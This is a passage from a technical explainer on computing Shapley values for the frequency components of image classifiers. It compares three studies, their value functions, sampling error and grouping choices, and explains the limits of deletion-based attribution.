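The high frequencies hurt beside L, where they lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, and help beside M, where they raise it from 0.30 to 0.40. The coalition formula shows how these effects combine:

$$\phi_H=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(-0.10)+\tfrac16(0.10)+\tfrac13(0.05)=0.017$$

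H adds 0.05 when both other bands are present. Its positive and negative contributions in the other cases cancel, so its small positive value comes entirely from that 0.05.

Deleting H from the full image lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90. That loss of 0.05 is three times H's Shapley value, because deletion measures only what H adds when it joins last. Deleting L lowers the probability by 0.55, and so does deleting M, so the losses for the three bands add up to 1.15, more than the 0.85 to be divided among them. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an extreme case in which a group earns 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. The group loses the full 1 if any member leaves, but it cannot give every member that much. Testing each band alone gives too small a total in the three-band example, where the results add up to only 0.60.

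Another way to reach the Shapley values is to separate what bands do alone from what they do jointly. L adds 0.40 alone and M adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80, so the pair produces a bonus of 0.20. L and H together produce a penalty of 0.10, and M and H a bonus of 0.10. All these effects add up to 0.80, which leaves a bonus of 0.05 that appears only when all three bands are present. The Shapley value splits every bonus or penalty equally among the bands that produce it:

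| | Alone | L with M | L with H | M with H | All three | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.05 | – | 0.017 | 0.467 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.367 |
| H | 0 | – | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the network's responses shows that H should get exactly a third of the last bonus. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3$. With a baseline of zero, each variable gets a third of the product, however much the three differ in size. They reply that a convolutional network is approximately linear in the frequency components, so such cases should matter less. A single convolution is linear, but the network also has nonlinear steps between its layers and a final softmax. In a fully linear network, each wave would add the same amount to whichever coalition it joined,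 so there would be no need to average over orders.

Chen and colleagues call a component positive if its Shapley value for the true class is above zero in a given image, and negative if it is below. The value averages the component's effect over coalitions, so its sign may not match the component's effect in the full image. In the example, H is positive. If M and H together were worth 0.15 instead of 0.30, H's Shapley value would be −0.008, yet deleting H from the full image would still lower the prediction by 0.05.

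### Four axioms, applied to waves

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

Efficiency means that the values add up to the value of the full coalition. For an image,

$$\sum_i\phi_i=V(N)=f(X)-f(\varnothing),$$

so the waves share exactly the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the flat picture. In the example that is 0.85. If the output is a probability, the total can never exceed $1-f(\varnothing)$ or fall below $-f(\varnothing)$. It is negative whenever the network finds the true class less likely in the photograph than in the flat picture, which can happen after a successful attack.

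Symmetry means that two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. For example, the two mirrored coefficients of a wave get equal values because keeping either one alone and discarding the imaginary part gives the same half-strength wave. Symmetry does not cover two waves of the same spatial frequency but different orientation, since a network may respond strongly to vertical stripes and hardly at all to horizontal ones. Values can therefore vary a good deal within a ring of the spectrum.

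A null player never changes the output, so its value is zero. With a baseline of zero, any wave that the image doesn't contain is a null player, since masking it changes nothing. Any wave that the network doesn't respond to is also a null player. But a value of zero does not prove that a wave has no effect. If the full image in the example were worth 0.80 instead of 0.85, H would have a value of zero, even though it would still lower the probability by 0.10 when added to L and raise it by 0.10 when added to M.

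Linearity concerns games that are sums of other games. If we average the outputs of two networks, each wave's value for the combined network is the average of its values for the two, as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out for combined models in general. Likewise, averaging the values at one position in the spectrum over a thousand photographs gives the same result as averaging the thousand value functions and then computing Shapley values once. Averages over a dataset therefore obey the axioms too, although they hide how much the photographs differ.

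The axioms determine how to share the value once $V$ is fixed, but they don't determine $V$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the uniqueness proof is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers define $V$ in many ways and get very different answers, all called Shapley values. Their example is a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten measurements but uses only three of them. Under one popular definition, an absent measurement takes values typical of patients who match on the measurements that are present. The seven unused measurements then received credit, because knowing them changes what one expects of the others. They received none when absent measurements were set to a fixed baseline. The null-player axiom held in both games, but it guaranteed no credit for measurements the model ignores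 only when the baseline was fixed.

### Three value functions for frequencies

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in absent features: drawing them at random from the data, drawing them conditional on the features that are present, and generating them from a causal model. Studies of frequencies have mostly used random draws or zeros. Chen and colleagues use zeros, so their method is an example of what Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley.

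The game of de Mijolla and colleagues is a case of Random Baseline Shapley, in which the missing waves come from other images. For each coalition, they keep its waves from the image $X$, take all the other waves from a second image $X'$, transform the mixture back into a picture, and average the network's output over many choices of $X'$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X'}\Big[f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\sigma_S\odot F_X+(1-\sigma_S)\odot F_{X'})\big)_y\Big]$$

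When no waves of $X$ are present, the network sees a different photograph. The Shapley values therefore add up to the probability of class $y$ for $X$ minus the average probability of that class for other images. The mean color of $X$ is also a player, so the average green of a frog picture can receive a positive Shapley value.

The two games can give weak waves different values, because one compares each wave with zero and the other compares it with waves of the same frequency from other images. A photograph of a plane in a clear sky, for example, has very little fine detail. With a baseline of zero, its fine waves get values close to zero, because removing them hardly changes the picture. With the other baseline, removing them means adding the fine detail of fur, grass or brickwork, which may well make "plane" less likely. The fine waves then get positive values even though they are nearly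 absent from the photograph.

De Mijolla and colleagues also average the Shapley values over a dataset, computing each image's values for the probability of its true class. The averages add up to the mean probability of the true class minus a baseline that depends on how common each class is. With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, this baseline is exactly 0.1, because the network's ten probabilities for any image add up to one. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on average, the averaged values add up to 0.8.

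I-ASIDE, the method of Luo and colleagues, works with whole datasets from the start. Its players are bands, eight of them in the main experiments, with square edges instead of round ones. The baseline is zero. The value of a coalition is the average logarithm of the probability of the true class, minus the same average when no band is present:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\big[\log f(X_S)_y\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\big[\log f(X_\varnothing)_y\big]$$

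$X_S$ is the image with only the frequency bands in $S$ kept, and $f$ is the model's predicted probability. The lowest band includes the image's mean, so $X_\varnothing$ is an array of zeros rather than a uniform image of its average colour.

The logarithm links the game to information theory. Luo and colleagues show that the information the filtered images contain about the class equals $v(S)$ plus a constant plus a gap, which measures how much of that information the network fails to use. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, because both are tenfold, even though the second is a hundred times larger in plain probability. Images that the network gets badly wrong can therefore weigh heavily in an average of logarithms.

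By linearity, the I-ASIDE value of a band is the average of the values it would have for each image separately. I-ASIDE computes only this average, so it cannot show that a band helps in one image and hurts in another. Luo and colleagues then subtract the smallest of the eight values from all of them and divide the results by their sum. This leaves no negative values, and the band with the smallest value always ends up at zero, whether it helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

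Applying these steps to the three-band example, as if the dataset consisted of that one image, shows how much each choice matters:

| | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, probability | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.017 |
| As shares of the total | 54.9% | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Shapley values, log-probability | 1.239 | 0.984 | 0.029 |
| As shares of the total | 55.0% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| After I-ASIDE's rescaling | 55.9% | 44.1% | 0% |

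Here the logarithm makes little difference to L and M but cuts H's share by about a third, and the rescaling then removes the rest. Luo and colleagues want the rescaled numbers for comparing the overall profiles of networks, and they are good for that, but they are less suited to determining whether high frequencies do harm.

| | Chen and colleagues | De Mijolla and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
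|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Single coefficients, without the mean | Mirrored pairs or whole bands, with the mean | Bands, with the mean |
| An absent wave becomes | Zero | The same wave from other images | Zero |
| Output | True class, probably as a probability | Probability of a chosen class | Log-probability of the true class |
| Values for single images | Yes | Yes | No |

### Which study came first

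In October 2020, De Mijolla and colleagues published Shapley values for the frequencies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, including a comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They also tried the method on a collection of textures, where the values peaked at the frequencies of the repeating patterns in "banded" and "woven" pictures. Although this work came first, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply the Shapley value to the frequency domain of deep networks. They cite another paper by some of the same researchers, but not the 2020 paper.

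The underlying idea is a little older still. In March 2020, Singh, Ha and colleagues pointed out in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* that one can place the inverse Fourier transform in front of a trained network and treat the two as a single function whose inputs are waves. Any method that assigns credit to inputs can then assign it to waves. They used this to find which scales mattered to a network that estimates the amount of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. Their preferred method was not the Shapley value, but they compared it with SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, in a test on random numbers. A single frequency determined the correct label, and each method had to give that frequency the most credit. SHAP failed in 4.0% of cases and their preferred method in 0.4%. So estimated Shapley values can usually identify a frequency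 that matters, at least in a case this simple.

Engineers have since used SHAP in a similar way to diagnose faults in machines. According to *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), a fault is often hard to recognise from the moments in a recording that influenced a network, but easier to recognise from the frequencies that did. Luo and colleagues, who introduced I-ASIDE in 2024, cite neither of the two earlier studies of image frequencies.

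Chen and colleagues added a game with a fixed baseline of zero and a constant mean, and made more use of the signs of the Shapley values. They rebuilt photographs from only the positive or only the negative components, compared the values across classes, and used the negative components to train networks that are harder to fool.

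## How are the values computed, and how precise are they?

A computer can try all 256 coalitions in a game with eight players. The CIFAR-10 game of Chen and colleagues has 256 players even after they group neighbouring waves. That gives $2^{256}$ coalitions, a 78-digit number, so they estimate each Shapley value from a random sample of player orders. The random error is small on average but can leave the sign of a weak component in doubt. The way researchers group the waves also changes the values, even with unlimited computing time.

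### Sampling the orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders, so the average over a random selection of orders estimates it, much as a poll estimates a vote. Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed this method in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Applied to the waves of one image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the image's Fourier coefficients and group them into players.
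2. Keep only the mean, and record the network's output for the true class on this flat picture.
3. Put the players in a random order.
4. Add the first player's coefficients, transform the result back into a picture, run the network on it and record how much the output changed. Do the same with each further player until the image is complete.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random orders until there are $m$ of them.
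6. Average the $m$ changes recorded for each player. For player $i$, this average is the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ of the Shapley value $\phi_i$.

One order yields a marginal contribution for every player. The image that ends one step also begins the next, so each order requires only one run of the network per player.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates would be right on average. Within each order, the changes add up exactly to $f(X)-f(\varnothing)$, because every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. The estimated values therefore satisfy the efficiency axiom after a single order, even if the individual values are inaccurate, so a correct total is not evidence that they are precise.

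### Three studies, three sizes of game

Chen and colleagues divide the spectrum into a grid of square patches, each of which acts as one player. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has images of the same size in a hundred classes), they use a 16-by-16 grid with 2 by 2 neighbouring coefficients in each patch, and sample 2,000 orders for each image. For ImageNet, they use a 32-by-32 grid with 7 by 7 coefficients in each patch, and sample 1,000 orders. The patch that contains the zero frequency has one coefficient fewer because the mean stays fixed.

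The paper describes the contribution of each individual frequency component, but it assigns values only to patches of the spectrum, so all the waves in a patch share one value. On CIFAR-10 the difference is modest, because the waves in a patch have similar fineness and orientation, except near the centre of the spectrum. On ImageNet it matters more at low frequencies. One of the four patches that meet at the centre contains waves with a single cycle per image and waves with more than eight, and these include some of the strongest waves in a typical photograph.

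The other two studies made different compromises. On CIFAR-10, de Mijolla and colleagues estimated a separate value for every mirrored pair, using 10,000 random samples. For 224-pixel ImageNet pictures, they grouped the frequencies into 25 bands and again used 10,000 samples. Trying every coalition of 25 bands would take about 34 million network runs for a single image and baseline. Luo and colleagues used only eight bands and tried every coalition.

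| Study | Images | Players | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 256 patches | 2,000 orders per image |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1,024 patches | 1,000 orders per image |
| De Mijolla and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 514 pairs or single coefficients | 10,000 samples per player |
| De Mijolla and colleagues | ImageNet | 25 bands | 10,000 samples per band |
| Luo and colleagues | ImageNet | 8 square bands | All 256 coalitions, 200 images |

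Trying all 256 coalitions on 200 images takes 51,200 network runs, a tenth of the 512,000 that Chen and colleagues need for a single CIFAR-10 image. But each extra band doubles the number of runs, so the exact method is practical only for a small number of bands.

The I-ASIDE values are exact for the 200 chosen images but are estimates for the dataset they came from. Luo and colleagues bound the estimation error by $2^{M-1}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/K}$, where $M$ is the number of bands, $K$ the number of images and $\mathrm{Var}$ the largest variance of a marginal contribution between images. With 8 bands and 200 images, the bound is about nine standard deviations, which is too loose to be useful. The factor $2^{M-1}$ is unnecessary because the Shapley weights add up to one, so the weighted average of the errors cannot exceed the largest error. Without the factor, the figure is about 7% of a standard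 deviation. Luo and colleagues also observed that successive estimates differ less as the number of images grows, which is encouraging but doesn't establish accuracy, since two similar estimates can both be off.

### How large is the random error?

The error of a sampled Shapley value depends on how much the player's marginal contribution varies from order to order. If its variance is $\sigma^2$, the average over $m$ independent orders has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, used Chebyshev's inequality to turn this into a guarantee:

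$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\epsilon\big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{m\epsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\epsilon^2}$$

orders are enough to keep the probability of an error of $\epsilon$ or more at or below $\delta$.

Chen and colleagues measured the variance for the first 200 training images in each CIFAR-10 class and got an average of 0.001814 per patch. They chose a tolerance of 0.005 and a failure probability of 5%:

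$$m\ge\frac{0.001814}{0.05\times0.005^2}\approx1{,}450$$

They then settled on 2,000 orders, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.001814/2000}\approx0.00095$.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the size of the values. If the output is a probability, the values of an image's 256 patches add up to at most 1, so their average is below 0.004, which is smaller than the tolerance of 0.005. But Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound, because it holds for any distribution with the given variance. If the errors follow a bell curve, as they roughly should after thousands of orders, about 280 orders would meet the same tolerance, and with 2,000 orders 95% of the estimates would lie within 0.0019 of the true value. Maleki and colleagues avoid the bell curve because it is exact only for an infinite number of orders, and nobody can say how wrong it is for a finite number without knowing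 more about the distribution.

Even on the bell-curve assumption, the signs of the smallest values are unreliable:

| True Shapley value | Chance that the estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 30% |
| 0.001 | 15% |
| 0.002 | 2% |
| 0.004 | Below 0.01% |

These chances assume that every patch has the average variance. The guarantee strictly requires each patch's own variance, or the largest variance if the same orders are used for all patches. A patch with ten times the average variance would need about 14,500 orders. When Chen and colleagues repeated their measurement five times, the results varied more at low frequencies than at high ones. The errors are therefore probably larger than 0.00095 for the strong coarse patches and smaller for the weak fine ones, so the signs of the fine patches are probably somewhat more reliable than they appear in the table.

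The guarantee also applies to each patch separately, so a failure probability of 5% allows an average of about 13 of an image's 256 patches to miss the tolerance. It depends, too, on knowing the variance. If we knew only that a probability can rise or fall by at most 1 at each step, the corresponding formula from Maleki and colleagues, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would require about 295,000 orders.

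Averages over images are much more precise, because independent errors tend to cancel. Averaging a patch's value over 100 images reduces the standard error from sampling to about 0.0001. Random error is mainly a problem for claims about a weak component in a single image. It affects the pictures that Chen and colleagues rebuild from all the positive or all the negative components, since a patch with a value near zero goes into one or the other largely by chance.

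The errors on ImageNet are harder to judge because Chen and colleagues give no variance for this dataset and chose 1,000 orders to limit computing time. With 1,024 patches, the average value is below 0.001. If, as a rough guess, four times as many patches meant a quarter of the variance per patch, the standard error would be 0.0007. That is nearly as large as the average value, so only the stronger patches in an ImageNet heat map would have reliable signs.

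### What the variance reveals about the network

The variance of 0.001814 is also relevant to Chen and colleagues' claim that a convolutional network is approximately linear in the frequency components. In a fully linear network, the variance would be zero. Here the standard deviation is 0.043, more than ten times the average Shapley value, so a patch's contribution depends heavily on which other patches are present. The game as a whole is therefore far from linear, though some of this may come from the final softmax rather than the convolutional layers.

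That comparison assumes the output is a probability, as the script name in Chen and colleagues' code suggests. The small steps support this assumption. Raw scores from a trained CIFAR-10 classifier often exceed 10, so they would usually change by larger amounts as a flat picture becomes a photograph in 256 steps.

### Computing time and faster estimators

Chen and colleagues timed the calculation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti:

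| Orders | Grid of patches | Network runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 by 16 | 256,000 | 79.6 |
| 2,000 | 16 by 16 | 512,000 | 151.5 |
| 1,000 | 32 by 32 | About 1.0 million | 357.4 |
| 2,000 | 32 by 32 | About 2.0 million | 630.7 |

On a 32-by-32-pixel image, the 32-by-32 grid gives each coefficient its own value. Grouping coefficients into larger patches cuts the time by a factor of more than four. At 151.5 seconds per image, the 1,500 images that Chen and colleagues later used in training would take about 63 hours, and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take almost 88 days.

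Choosing the orders more carefully can reduce the error for the same amount of computation. Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, draw orders in pairs whose marginal contributions tend to fall on opposite sides of the Shapley value. In five of their eight test games, this improved the estimates by almost 60% on average. But they search for a good pairing separately for each player, which is unattractive with 256 players.

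A simpler pairing, which would suit the frequency game better, is to follow each random order with its reverse. The waves that came before a given wave then come after it, so its two marginal contributions involve complementary sets of other waves. If waves affected the output only singly and in pairs, the average of the two contributions would equal the Shapley value exactly, because each partner would come before the wave in exactly one of the two orders and the average would include half of every pairwise bonus or penalty. In the three-band game, averaging over the order L, M, H and its reverse gives 0.475, 0.350 and 0.025, already close to the true 0.467, 0.367 and 0.017. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) applies the same principle to coalitions, pairing each with its complement to reduce variance.

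*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes kernel herding, which picks each new order so that the whole set covers the possible orders evenly. Under certain conditions, the error with $m$ orders falls in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. Selecting the orders takes extra time, which grows with $m^2$. This could be worthwhile for images because the selection does not depend on the network or the photograph, so one good set of orders for 256 patches could be reused for every image.

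Other estimators do not compute marginal contributions. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) uses the value of each sampled coalition to update the estimates for all players at once. For a fixed number of network runs, the bound on its squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, whereas earlier bounds grew in proportion to the number. But the bound also depends on how much the output varies between whole filtered pictures, which may be far more than one patch changes it, so the advantage for the frequency game is uncertain.

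Shapley values can also be computed by regression, which assigns each player a number so that the numbers in each coalition add up as closely as possible to the coalition's value. With the right weights on the coalitions, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) fits these numbers to a sample of coalitions. According to *RelShap* (2026), Leverage SHAP first divides the sampling effort among coalition sizes, treating all coalitions of the same size alike, and then corrects for this choice with weights in the regression.

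*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls Leverage SHAP the state of the art and goes further by fitting a learned function to the game. The better this function matches the network's responses, the smaller the remaining error. In a linear game, Leverage SHAP recovers the exact values once the sample contains enough different coalitions. If convolutional networks were as linear as Chen and colleagues suggest, a few hundred pictures could replace their 512,000. Their variance figure makes so large a reduction unlikely, but a more flexible function might capture much of the patches' combined effect.

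### Grouping waves changes the answer

A band's Shapley value is generally not the sum of the values of its waves. For example, if the middle and high bands of the three-band game become one player, that player gets 0.375, whereas the two separate values add up to 0.383. The difference of 0.008 goes to the low band.

The change comes from the bonus of 0.05 that appears only when all three bands are present. Together, M and H receive two thirds of it as separate players but only half as a single player. More generally, if an effect requires $k$ waves from a group and $j$ players outside it, the group receives $k/(k+j)$ of the effect before merging and $1/(1+j)$ afterwards. Merging changes nothing if the effect involves only one wave from the group or no players outside it.

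The change is tiny in this example, but it can be large in others. A network might recognise an outline only when one coarse wave and nine fine waves are all present, with recognition adding 0.30 to the probability of the true class. If each wave is a separate player, the nine fine waves get 0.27 in total. If they are merged into one high-frequency band, the band gets 0.15, the same as the coarse wave, even though the network, the picture and the probabilities have not changed.

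Because a spectrum contains many more fine waves than coarse ones, dividing it into small pieces tends to give high frequencies a larger share of such joint effects. That share is negative if the effect lowers the output. Studies that divide the spectrum differently are therefore harder to compare. On CIFAR-10, de Mijolla and colleagues calculated values for separate pairs and then sorted them into bands, but on ImageNet they merged the waves into bands first, so the two sets of curves measure slightly different things. Luo and colleagues also merged the waves first, while Chen and colleagues calculated values for separate patches and then averaged them.

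General-purpose software leaves the grouping to the user. For example, Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* treats every input number as a player by default, but the user can supply a feature mask that groups inputs so that each group counts as one player. Bands suit questions about coarse and fine detail as a whole, while small patches suit questions about particular waves.

### Patches that cut waves in half

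The patches create another complication because they can separate the two mirrored coefficients that most waves occupy on opposite sides of the centre. A 32-by-32 spectrum has 510 such pairs, plus four coefficients, including the mean, that are their own mirror images. A ring around the centre keeps each pair together because both members are the same distance from the centre. So do the square bands of Luo and colleagues, who preferred squares because large circles run off the edges of the spectrum and leave the outer rings incomplete.

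None of the 2-by-2 or 7-by-7 patches that Chen and colleagues use contains both of a wave's coefficients. The grid also isn't quite symmetric about the zero frequency, so the partners of the four coefficients in a CIFAR-10 patch lie in four different patches. Almost every coalition therefore includes only one of the two coefficients for some waves, which leaves complex numbers in the image.

Keeping only the real part shows those waves at half strength. To see why, let $\tilde\sigma_S(u,v)=\sigma_S(-u,-v)$ be the mask turned half a circle around the zero frequency. For a real image,

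$$\mathrm{Re}\,\mathcal F^{-1}(\sigma_S\odot F)=\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_S+\tilde\sigma_S}{2}\odot F\right).$$

Taking the real part of a picture averages it with its complex conjugate, and conjugation swaps the mirrored coefficients, so each entry of the mask is in effect 1, ½ or 0. On average, over the whole sequence of pictures in a random order, a third of the paired waves are at half strength.

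Splitting a wave into two players would not change its total value in a linear network, but it can in a nonlinear one. Suppose a wave raises the output by 1 when a second player is also present and does nothing otherwise. If the wave is a single player, it and the second player each get 0.5. Now split the wave into halves, and let $g$ be the output when the second player is present with only one half. The two halves together get $(2-g)/3$, and the second player gets $(1+g)/3$. With $g=0.5$, the division stays equal. If the wave has no effect at half strength, so that $g=0$, its share rises to two thirds. If it has its full effect at half strength, so that $g=1$, its share falls to one third.

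Splitting a wave across two patches also blurs the distinction between positive and negative components. The two halves share their patches with different neighbours, so one patch can have a positive value and the other a negative one. Keeping only the real part would then make the wave appear at half strength in both the picture rebuilt from positive components and the one rebuilt from negative components.

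Neither the paper nor the instructions released with its code specifies how the complex numbers become brightnesses. The usual choice is to take the real part, but taking magnitudes instead would make negative brightnesses positive and give the network different images. Reproduced values may therefore not be comparable with the paper's unless this step matches the one in the sampling script.

Putting mirrored coefficients in the same player, as de Mijolla and colleagues do, removes the ambiguity. If each player held about four distinct waves, this would also halve the number of players on CIFAR-10, to roughly 128, and the time per order. Using full rings as players removes the ambiguity too, but hides any differences between orientations.

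## Does deleting a frequency show how far the network relies on it?

Even an exact Shapley value only measures how a network's output changes when frequencies are removed from an image. It doesn't show whether the network relies on those frequencies to classify an ordinary photograph, which is what researchers usually want to know. The network may misclassify a filtered image because the filter removed information it relies on, or because the image is unlike anything in its training data. It may also classify an image correctly without a frequency it normally uses, because another frequency carries the same information.

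### Removing a wave and removing a pixel

Most attribution methods for images delete pixels, often by painting them black, which creates sharp edges around the black areas. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that these high-frequency edges can change the output by themselves, and that blacking out pixels at random creates enough of them to easily confuse the network. Blurring the pixels instead doesn't solve the problem. According to *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022), a slight blur adds almost no artifacts but removes very little information, while a stronger blur removes more information but is more likely to create artifacts.

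*Fourier Feature Attribution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that deleting a frequency avoids this difficulty, because setting a Fourier coefficient to zero removes a wave from the image, whereas setting a pixel to zero adds a sharp pulse that cancels the pixel.

The argument only works if waves are the true parts of an image. An image is equally a sum of single pixels, so blacking out a pixel is mathematically as much a removal as deleting a wave. In the pixel description, blacking out a pixel removes exactly one part, while deleting a wave alters nearly every pixel. In a row of four pixels with brightnesses 12, 0, 0, 0, deleting the finest wave changes all four brightnesses by 3, and blacking out the first pixel changes all four Fourier coefficients by 12.

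Deleting waves also creates artifacts, such as ringing. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, raise this problem for recordings such as speech and brain waves. They split each recording with filters that fade out gradually at the edges of each band, instead of zeroing coefficients. To test an explanation, they kept only its top-ranked tenth of the frequencies and measured the probability of the true class. Their method reached 0.91 on spoken digits and 0.75 on sleep stages, compared with 0.86 and 0.64 for a method that zeroes coefficients. The two were about equal on the other four tasks. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gradual edges may not explain the whole gain.

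Liu and colleagues' experiments support ranking waves instead of pixels better than their argument does. They multiply an image, pixel by pixel, by the gradient of the network's loss, and score each wave by how much stronger it is in this product than in the image. They then delete the lowest-scoring waves. On ImageNet, keeping the top 8% of the waves preserved a vision transformer's decision for 80% of the images, and keeping the top 10% preserved a ResNet-50's decision for 70%. None of the pixel rankings they tried did as well.

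So a small set of waves can be enough for a decision, but the network may not depend on that set when the whole picture is present, since a different small set might work as well. The waves were also chosen using the network's gradient, which could favour combinations that happen to trigger the right answer. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes the same danger for pixels, where masks optimised to change a network's output developed fine structures that exploited its quirks and would almost never appear in ordinary pictures. The ranking by Liu and colleagues doesn't use this step-by-step optimisation, so the risk is probably smaller.

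### A single convolution keeps waves apart

Chen and colleagues give a different reason for working with waves. A filter $C$ slides over an image $X$ and computes, at position $(i,j)$,

$$f_C(X)(i,j)=\sum_{m,n}X(i+m,\,j+n)\,C(m,n).$$

Writing each pixel as its sum of waves and changing the order of the sums gives

$$f_C(X)(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}F(u,v)\left[\frac{1}{d_1d_2}\sum_{m,n}e^{i2\pi\left(\frac{(i+m)u}{d_1}+\frac{(j+n)v}{d_2}\right)}C(m,n)\right].$$

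The expression in brackets is the filter's output for a picture $E_{u,v}$ whose spectrum has a single coefficient, equal to 1. Therefore

$$f_C(X)=\sum_{u,v}F(u,v)\,f_C(E_{u,v}),$$

and the filter's response to a photograph is the sum of its responses to the separate waves. Chen and colleagues conclude that the baseline for a wave is "naturally zero".

The derivation is correct but doesn't support that conclusion. It uses only the fact that a convolution is linear, so the same steps would split the output into responses to single pixels. Waves do have one real advantage. The factor that depends on $i$ and $j$ can move outside the inner sum, so each wave comes out as the same wave multiplied by a number, whereas a single bright pixel spreads into its neighbours. (Many networks pad the borders of the image with zeros, and there even this is only approximately true.)

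Linearity doesn't single out zero as the baseline either. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model with independent features. If the model multiplies feature $x_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$, the value is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-b_i),$$

where the baseline $b_i$ is the feature's average. Any other fixed baseline would enter the formula in the same way. In a perfectly linear network, then, a wave's value would no longer depend on the other waves, but it would still depend on the baseline.

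### The layers in between mix them

After a convolution, most networks apply a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a row contains only a coarse wave, 6, 0, −6, 0. The rectifier turns it into 6, 0, 0, 0, which is the sum of a mean of 1.5, a coarse wave of height 3 and the finest wave with height 1.5. The rectifier has added the finest wave, and the next layer's filters can respond to it. A network can therefore use fine patterns in its inner layers even when the picture has no fine waves.

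The rectifier also makes the effect of one wave depend on what else is present:

| Input to the rectifier | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the coarse wave alone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for a constant 6 alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of the two outputs | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Output for both together | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With the constant present, nothing is negative, so the rectifier changes nothing and no new wave appears.

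For these reasons, the decomposition of one convolution can't justify the claim of Chen and colleagues that the whole network is approximately linear in the waves. A network built from convolutions and rectifiers does respond linearly, at least in its raw class scores, to any change to the photograph that leaves every rectifier's input on the same side of zero. But the frequency game starts with a flat picture and ends with a photograph, a change large enough that many rectifiers must switch on or off along the way. The large variance that Chen and colleagues measured between orders confirms this.

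### Pictures unlike any photograph

A network has learned little about inputs that never occur in its training data, but its responses to them still affect Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues consider this a basic flaw of methods that replace some features without taking the others into account.

It is possible to work out how strange the pictures in the frequency game are. Suppose that a coalition keeps each wave with probability $p$, so that the mask $\sigma$ is 1 for a kept wave and 0 for a deleted one. Then

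$$\sigma F=pF+(\sigma-p)F.$$

The term $pF$ is the original photograph with its contrast reduced. The term $(\sigma-p)F$ contains the same waves with their strengths and signs changed at random. Leaving aside the mean, the first term has on average $p^2$ of the original energy and the second has $p(1-p)$, so the two are equally strong when half the waves are missing. Deleting waves at random therefore removes information and also adds noise that has the spectrum of a photograph.

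The photograph is nine times as strong as the scramble when a tenth of the waves are missing, and a ninth as strong when nine tenths are missing. The Shapley value weights every coalition size equally, so all these cases count equally in the average. In the game of Chen and colleagues, a wave can also be present at half strength. If their software keeps only the real part of each picture, the scramble has half as much energy.

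In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested whether such inputs can make an explanation wrong, using a case where they knew the right answer. They generated data points of 20 numbers each. In an ordinary point, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation would give those five numbers the largest Shapley values.

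When Frye and colleagues filled in missing values at random from other data points, the explanation was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Errors were far rarer when they drew the missing values from those compatible with the values present. Random filling had turned ordinary points into outliers, so the detector was responding to the filling method.

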